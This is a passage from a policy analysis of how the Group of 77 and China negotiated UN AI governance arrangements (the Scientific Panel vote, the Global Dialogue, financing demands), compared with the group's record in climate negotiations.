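Global Partners Digital criticised Rev 2 for other reasons, calling it a "clear regression" because it made appointments more "state-centric" and reduced stakeholder engagement to a single plenary segment. The complaint about engagement is hard to dispute, but the one about appointments is only partly right, because Rev 2 also abolished the Plenary on AI, the most state-centric part of Rev 1, and left the choice of names to the Secretary-General. Civil society did lose a committee that might have limited governments' influence over the list. The organisation also feared that the Group of 77's emphasis on member states would leave little room for anyone else, and the final rule on nominations gives that fear some support.

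### The vote on the Panel's members

The Secretary-General's list came before the Assembly on 12 February 2026, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called both bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

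Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, had just supported the list and regretted the call for a vote. Two of the four states that withheld their support, Paraguay and Tunisia, are members of the group. Two dissenters is still well below the group's usual rate. Ukraine objected because it suspected that Russia's nominee had a conflict of interest, a concern unrelated to the group.

The low turnout is more striking. Of the UN's 193 members, 121 voted and 72 did not, whereas at least 173 had voted on the 2023 tax resolution. At least 60 or so of the yes votes must have come from the group, because only about 60 states are outside it and two of those, the United States and Ukraine, did not vote yes. If all 27 EU members, which welcomed the appointments, voted in favour, then at most 90 of the group's members did, and at least 40 or so did not vote. Some delegations may have been absent and others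 may have wanted to avoid opposing Washington on the record, but the tally does not show which.

The result shows broad acceptance of the Panel but is a poor measure of the group's power. Only two states voted against, so the yes votes from outside the group would probably have been enough. The EU spoke for many partners, including Canada, Australia and South Korea, and the United Kingdom engaged with the Panel by asking it to publish its working procedures. The United States was nearly alone in this dispute, and most developed countries that spoke were on the same side as the group.

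### Requests for the first Dialogue

Once the two bodies existed, the Group of 77 raised financing again. In January 2026 it asked that discussions of AI governance come with "adequate financing, capacity-building, and technology transfer", and welcomed the Secretary-General's report on financing options. On 8 April, responding to the Co-Chairs' plan for the Dialogue, it asked for attention to finance, including the Global Fund on AI. It also asked for a discussion of AI's environmental effects, naming the energy and water that data centres use and the minerals that often come from the Global South. Finally, it asked what the UN had done about the travel support in resolution 79/325.

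Finance received some attention but no commitment. One of the four thematic clusters the United Nations announced, on bridging AI divides, covered capacity-building, access and "digital foundations", but neither finance nor the Global Fund appears in its description. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Co-Chairs' summary identifies four areas of emerging convergence. In one of them, "sustained investment" and access to relevant technologies are described as "essential". According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary also notes calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. None of the four areas includes a fund, a sum or a donor, and they refer to access to technology rather than its transfer.

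The Group of 77's own demands had become less specific by July. In May it still wanted technology transfer "on fair and equitable terms" and "adequate, predictable and accessible" finance. At the Dialogue, it asked for technology transfer without specifying terms and called on states to put "innovative voluntary financing options" into operation, but did not mention the Global Fund. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) took a similar position, warning that countries without the capacity to build AI risk depending on foreign systems, some of them trained on those countries' own data.

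The environment did not become a theme either. The title of the relevant cluster lists social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical dimensions, and none of the four areas of convergence mentions environmental effects. The group is partly responsible for this gap, because it had accepted resolution 79/325, from which the cluster's list was taken, and had not raised the subject in its statements of February and March 2025. By April 2026 it was asking the Co-Chairs to go beyond a list that states had already negotiated. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, observes that the Co-Chairs had to design the clusters carefully to keep the support of every state, which would have left them little room for additions.

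There was at least a mechanism for travel support, as the Dialogue's UN-run website had a page on participation support. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries. Even if every state outside the group attended, about 100 of the group's members must have attended too. The count doesn't show how many of them needed help with the fare, and a government that already has diplomats in Geneva can attend without sending anyone from its capital.

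The timetable was a clearer setback for small delegations. In April the group had thanked the Co-Chairs for avoiding simultaneous sessions. However, eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists two thematic discussions in the same two hours of the first afternoon, one on AI's opportunities and implications and the other on AI divides. The group had wanted to raise labour markets and sanctions in the first and finance in the second, so a one-person delegation had to choose between them. The group had also asked for a longer, undivided governmental segment, but the opening high-level plenary still had two parts, with two hours for the governmental one. Shared equally among the 163 delegations, that would have been about 44 seconds each, although governments could also speak in other sessions.

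Even the purpose of the Dialogue was in dispute. In March 2025 the group insisted that it should not become "a coordination mechanism" for other initiatives. In the draft plan that the United Nations circulated, the Co-Chairs nevertheless proposed to "connect those efforts" already under way elsewhere. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists the closing plenary as "Dialogue of Dialogues".

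### The Panel's first report and the 2027 talks

The Panel presented a preliminary report on the first morning. Its 40 members had completed it in three months, according to *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), an article by China's state news agency, Xinhua. That is far faster than an IPCC assessment, and a government plenary would probably have made that schedule impossible.

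According to the Group of 77, the Panel's report found that AI capabilities, computing infrastructure, data, models and expertise are highly concentrated, and that both access to AI and the capacity to govern it are unevenly distributed. Without sustained investment in infrastructure, skills and institutions, AI could reinforce existing inequalities. The group took this as scientific confirmation of what developing countries had been arguing. It naturally emphasized the findings that supported its case, whereas the research institute IISD began its own account with the report's warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

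The Panel's findings may be more useful to the group than an IPCC-style text would have been. They come from experts independent of governments, so donors cannot easily dismiss them as a bargaining position. But the Panel may only synthesise existing research. If no one has studied AI in a poor country, it cannot commission that research. The Panel has since begun to publish thematic briefs, which partly make up for the quarterly digests that the group did not get.

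The Co-Chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The summary, which governments did not negotiate, acknowledges that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Group of 77 member, and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Their task is harder, because under paragraph 8 they must get governments to agree on common understandings in time for the Compact's review that September. The United States has called the whole process an overreach, and a single government could prevent agreement if it requires consensus.

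## Comparison with the group's record in climate negotiations

The Group of 77 and China has negotiated over climate change for more than three decades, also by consensus. It has obtained a binding treaty, an agreed reason for rich countries to pay, and several funds for them to pay into, all of which it lacks on AI. But the money has come late and in smaller amounts than the group wanted, and rich countries have transferred little technology.

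### A treaty with a reason to pay

In 1992 governments wrote the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities into the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. Under this principle every country must act, but developed countries must do more because they produced most past emissions and have greater means. The convention requires developed countries to provide "new and additional" finance and to promote access to environmentally sound technology. The group's leaders used much the same language in Havana in 2023, but they had no comparable treaty on AI to invoke.

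Under Article 4.7 of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, how far developing countries carry out their commitments depends on whether developed countries deliver finance and technology. This link is probably the main source of the group's bargaining power. Developed countries cannot stabilise the climate by cutting only their own emissions, so they need China, India and other large economies to act, and the group can ask for finance and technology in return. Small island states have hardly any emissions to cut, but as members of the group they benefit from the large emitters' bargaining power.

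The principle has weakened since. The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires every country to submit a climate plan and qualifies the principle with the words "in the light of different national circumstances". This gives developed countries grounds to expect more from the group's richer members. Chatham House's *Nepal's floods put the global loss and damage system to the test* (2026) predicted that a glacial flood in August would revive questions about the responsibilities of the largest emitters. China now emits more each year than any other country, so those questions concern the group too.

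### What the climate agreements have delivered

In 2009 developed countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year by 2020. They first reached the goal two years late, in 2022, with $115.9 billion, as Weise reported in *Rich countries meet climate aid goal but face pressure* (2026). The total rose to $132.8 billion in 2023 and $136.7 billion in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024*. The promise was part of a trade for emissions cuts. UNFCCC's draft *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), which governments never adopted, still tied the goal to "meaningful mitigation actions".

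These totals come from the OECD, whose members include most of the donors, and they make the result look better than it is. Low-income countries received only $9.6 billion in 2024, according to the OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026), and loans made up most of the public money. In *The Climate Finance Files*, a study for the campaign group ONE, Rivera, McNair and Haro Ruiz (2026) traced payments and found that developed countries paid out $60.4 billion in 2024, compared with $101.6 billion of public finance in the official statistics. Donors pay for long projects over several years, so they may still pay part of the difference.

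The Green Climate Fund, which governments agreed to create in 2010, is the group's most substantial institutional gain. Developing countries hold half the seats on its board. Donors announced $9.32 billion in the first fundraising round, according to the fund's *Status of Pledges and Contributions* (2026). That is about three times the UN's target for an AI fund. The fund's *15th Report of the GCF to COP* (2026) shows that the board has since approved $20.4 billion for 359 projects and programmes in 135 countries. In November, the Green Climate Fund (2026) announced that Solomon Islands, one of the countries it exists to help, had made the first pledge to its next round.

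The loss-and-damage fund, which pays for harm that countries could not avoid or adapt to, took longer. *Not the best climate for climate finance* (Awale, 2026) reports three decades of lobbying by developing countries. They first got two institutions with little money, an international mechanism from 2013 and a technical assistance network from 2019, according to the chronology in *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026). Governments agreed on a fund in 2022, when the group's chair was Pakistan, which had just suffered catastrophic floods.

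All contributions to this fund are voluntary. Climate Funds Update (2026) puts the initial pledges of 2023 at $661 million and new pledges over the next two years at only about $144 million. By 13 May 2026, contributors had pledged a total of $822 million but had paid in $456 million, according to the Loss and Damage Collaboration's *From plans to action* (2026). The fund's first grant, provisionally approved in October, was $21.6 million for Nepal after the August flood. Awale estimated that this was 0.4 per cent of the cost of recovery. On that estimate, the $456 million paid in by May would have covered less than a tenth of that cost.

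In 2024 the group demanded $1.3 trillion a year in climate finance. Developed countries agreed only to "take the lead" in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, less than a quarter of that sum. The agreement kept $1.3 trillion as a target for public and private finance from all sources, so no particular country owes it. States responded similarly to the group's demand for the means of implementation in the Compact, making their provision a shared task.

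Even the smaller goal looks doubtful. *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* (Gabbatiss, 2026) calculated that developed countries' pledges of direct public finance had dropped from about $40 billion a year to $11.7 billion. Germany, France and Japan had not yet announced new plans, so spending may fall less than pledges. But the treaty duties did not prevent the United States from withdrawing from international climate efforts altogether.

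Funding that does not depend on donors' budgets has also been scarce. The Adaptation Fund receives 2 per cent of the proceeds from carbon trading under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty. This share has raised $222 million, compared with $1.9 billion in pledges, according to *Climate Funds Pledge Tracker* (Thwaites, 2026). That is a discouraging precedent for the proposed contribution from technology platforms, which would not even be backed by a treaty.

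### Technology transfer after three decades

The climate record on technology is weaker than the record on money. *Implementing the Belém Technology Implementation Programme* (Yu, 2026) lists the times governments reaffirmed or elaborated the 1992 duty, starting with a framework agreed in Marrakesh in 2001. In 2010 they created the Technology Mechanism, made up of a policy committee and a centre that gives technical assistance. Yu concludes that technology transfer has nevertheless remained "largely unrealized". He writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, and sets out to reflect the group's priorities, so his verdict is close to the group's own.

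More specifically, he complains that the Mechanism counts outputs such as workshops rather than the technology countries deploy. The UN's tracker for the Compact has the same flaw in its entry on AI financing.

Governments put the Belém Technology Implementation Programme into operation at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. It covers obstacles to using technology, national innovation systems, the place of climate technology in national policy, help with fundable proposals, and mobilising support. Yu considers it the most significant mandate in recent years to move from discussion to implementation, but wants reliable funding and action on patents and licence terms. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) includes the programme among the decisions that governments adopted relatively smoothly. That may be because much of the programme concerns planning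 and preparation, which require nothing from patent holders.

Developing countries have acquired a great deal of clean technology in the meantime, but mostly by buying it. Chinese manufacturers made solar panels cheap enough for poor countries to import without any concession from a Western government. Widely available open models could similarly improve access to AI, though a country would still need computing power and skilled staff to run them.

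### The two fields compared

| | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Binding treaties of 1992 and 2015 | Non-binding Compact and resolutions |
| Agreed basis for rich countries' obligations | Common but differentiated responsibilities | None |
| Standing funds | Several, including the Green Climate Fund and the loss-and-damage fund | A proposed Global Fund on AI |
| Time since the first main agreement | 34 years | 2 years |
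| Who holds the technology | Many manufacturers, with China dominant in solar panels | A few companies, mostly American and Chinese |
| What the group can withhold | Emissions cuts, and consent to decisions | Consent to texts, and participation |

Time explains part of the difference. Two years after the climate treaty, the Green Climate Fund was still 16 years away, so it is unfair to judge the group's AI diplomacy by the money raised so far. But the technology record gives little reason to expect that waiting will be enough.

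The last row probably matters more. Developed countries wanted emissions cuts that only developing countries could make, so they had to offer something in return. They want less from the group on AI. Its members could refuse to adopt common safety rules or boycott the Dialogue, but a boycott would put little pressure on the United States, which voted against the Panel in February 2026. Some members have minerals, data or large markets that AI companies need, but each controls its own and can get more by negotiating alone.

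In both fields the group can block a text, but blocking is only worth something when the other side needs the agreement.

Responsibility is harder to assign for AI than for climate change. Scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted and how much warming resulted, so a flooded country can argue that others owe it help. There is no equivalent argument for AI. The South Centre's warning about foreign systems trained on developing countries' data could become the start of one, but it is much harder to trace a loss to a particular model, and governments accepted no such claim in the Compact or resolution 79/325. The group's case for AI finance therefore rests on fairness, development needs and shared benefit, which are good reasons to help but do not identify who has to pay.

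The climate comparison also fails on ownership. A government can raise climate finance from its own budget, but it cannot give away a model that a company owns. American private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in 2025, about 95 times the UN's target for the AI fund, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited in Cai and Guan, 2026, *The Differentiated Global South*). Private companies own climate technology too, but competition among many manufacturers has made some of it cheap, whereas a few firms produce most of the leading AI models.

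### Divisions over climate

In climate talks, members of the group also negotiate through smaller blocs with conflicting interests. The Alliance of Small Island States includes countries that rising seas could make uninhabitable, while several members of the Arab Group depend on oil exports. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, among them China and India, resist new obligations for developing countries. The least developed countries, the African Group and two Latin American blocs also take their own positions.

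These blocs agree most on money. Hong reports that at COP31, the November 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, the Arab Group, the least developed countries, the Philippines and China all pressed for arrangements that would let the loss-and-damage fund pay out faster after disasters. The final text did not mention these arrangements explicitly, and it lost a phrase about "adequate and predictable" resources, much as the Compact had in 2024. Hong, who also writes for the Third World Network, calls this a huge compromise by developing countries. The Arab Group had also insisted on recalling a paragraph that makes developing countries' own contributions voluntary, which protects its wealthy members from having to pay.

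The group's members disagree over fossil fuels. S&P Global reported that more than 80 countries at the 2025 climate conference supported language on the transition away from fossil fuels, and more than 80 opposed it. Only about 60 states are outside the group, so both sides must have included some of its members.

The same dispute helped prevent an overall agreement in Antalya. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the final "pact", which lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing finance, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Governments also did not decide on a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation.

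Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the pact's collapse on the EU's threat to walk out. They also write for the Third World Network, and much of their account relies on unnamed sources. But even they describe some island states and least developed countries lobbying alongside the EU while others from the same blocs lobbied against it. Das (2026), in *COP31 ends with no major deal*, an article in an Indian environmental magazine, gives a broader explanation, including disagreements over finance, equity and historical responsibility. Governments still adopted decisions on many individual items, including seven on technology. Chatterjee and Kung consider the most significant of those to be the decision on who would host the technology centre.

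### Divisions over AI

On AI the group has so far kept its differences mostly out of sight, but they are large. Cai and Guan, of Fudan University in Shanghai, sort the countries of the Global South into four types by their capabilities and priorities:

- most African Union members put development first;
- Southeast Asian states, through their regional association ASEAN, balance competing sets of rules;
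- India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia seek autonomy in technology and regulation;
- Pacific and Caribbean island states work mainly within frameworks that regional and international bodies provide.

The gaps in capacity are wide. Africa has about 260 data centres, under 6 per cent of the American total. Cai and Guan conclude that the Global South is unlikely to become an institutionalised "third pole" in AI governance soon. They expect looser cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages. They study the Global South rather than the group as a negotiating bloc, and a bloc can agree on a UN text without agreeing on much else. Still, their typology may explain why the group's AI demands are so general. Every member can support capacity-building, even though a regulator in Brazil would spend the money differently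 from a ministry without reliable electricity.

China's position in the group is more awkward on AI than on climate. In climate negotiations, it can present itself as a developing country owed support, even if others dispute this. Cai and Guan discuss China alongside the United States and the EU as one of the three powers whose approaches to AI the Global South has to deal with. China is also one of the two countries that produce most of the leading models, so a demand for technology on preferential terms applies to Chinese companies as well as American ones. The least developed countries would gain from such terms, while China gains more from the group's opposition to restrictions on equipment. Middle powers such as India and the United Arab Emirates want to build their own industries.

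China and India have also pursued AI diplomacy outside the UN. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. It was the first summit held in a developing country in a series that began in Britain in 2023. States take part in such forums individually, not through the group's negotiator.

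One view is that these initiatives strengthen the group. If China offers poorer countries AI models and training, developed countries have a reason to make a better offer. Ideas can also move from a national initiative into the UN, as the Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building did in 2024. Cai and Guan see some room for this. They argue that developing countries can widen their options through regional bodies and BRICS, a club of large emerging economies, and that India can use its market and diplomacy to gain more influence. Both are academics at a Chinese university and presented their work at China's World AI Conference, so they have some reason to favour a variety of forums. Climate finance offers a partial precedent. *$102 Billion in Climate Finance Beyond the "Usual Suspects"* (Higgins, 2026) describes $102 billion from countries that are not traditionally considered contributors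 under the climate convention.

The opposing view, close to that of Naidu and Danish, is that parallel forums draw effort away from the UN. A government that gets computing power from China, or investment through a summit in New Delhi, also has less reason to push for a UN fund.

The initiatives probably help the group keep development on the agenda, but on finance the second view is more convincing. A provider that deals with countries one by one can choose its partners and set the terms, and the poorest members have the least to offer in return. China could reduce this problem by contributing to the proposed UN fund, where recipients would at least sit on the steering committee.
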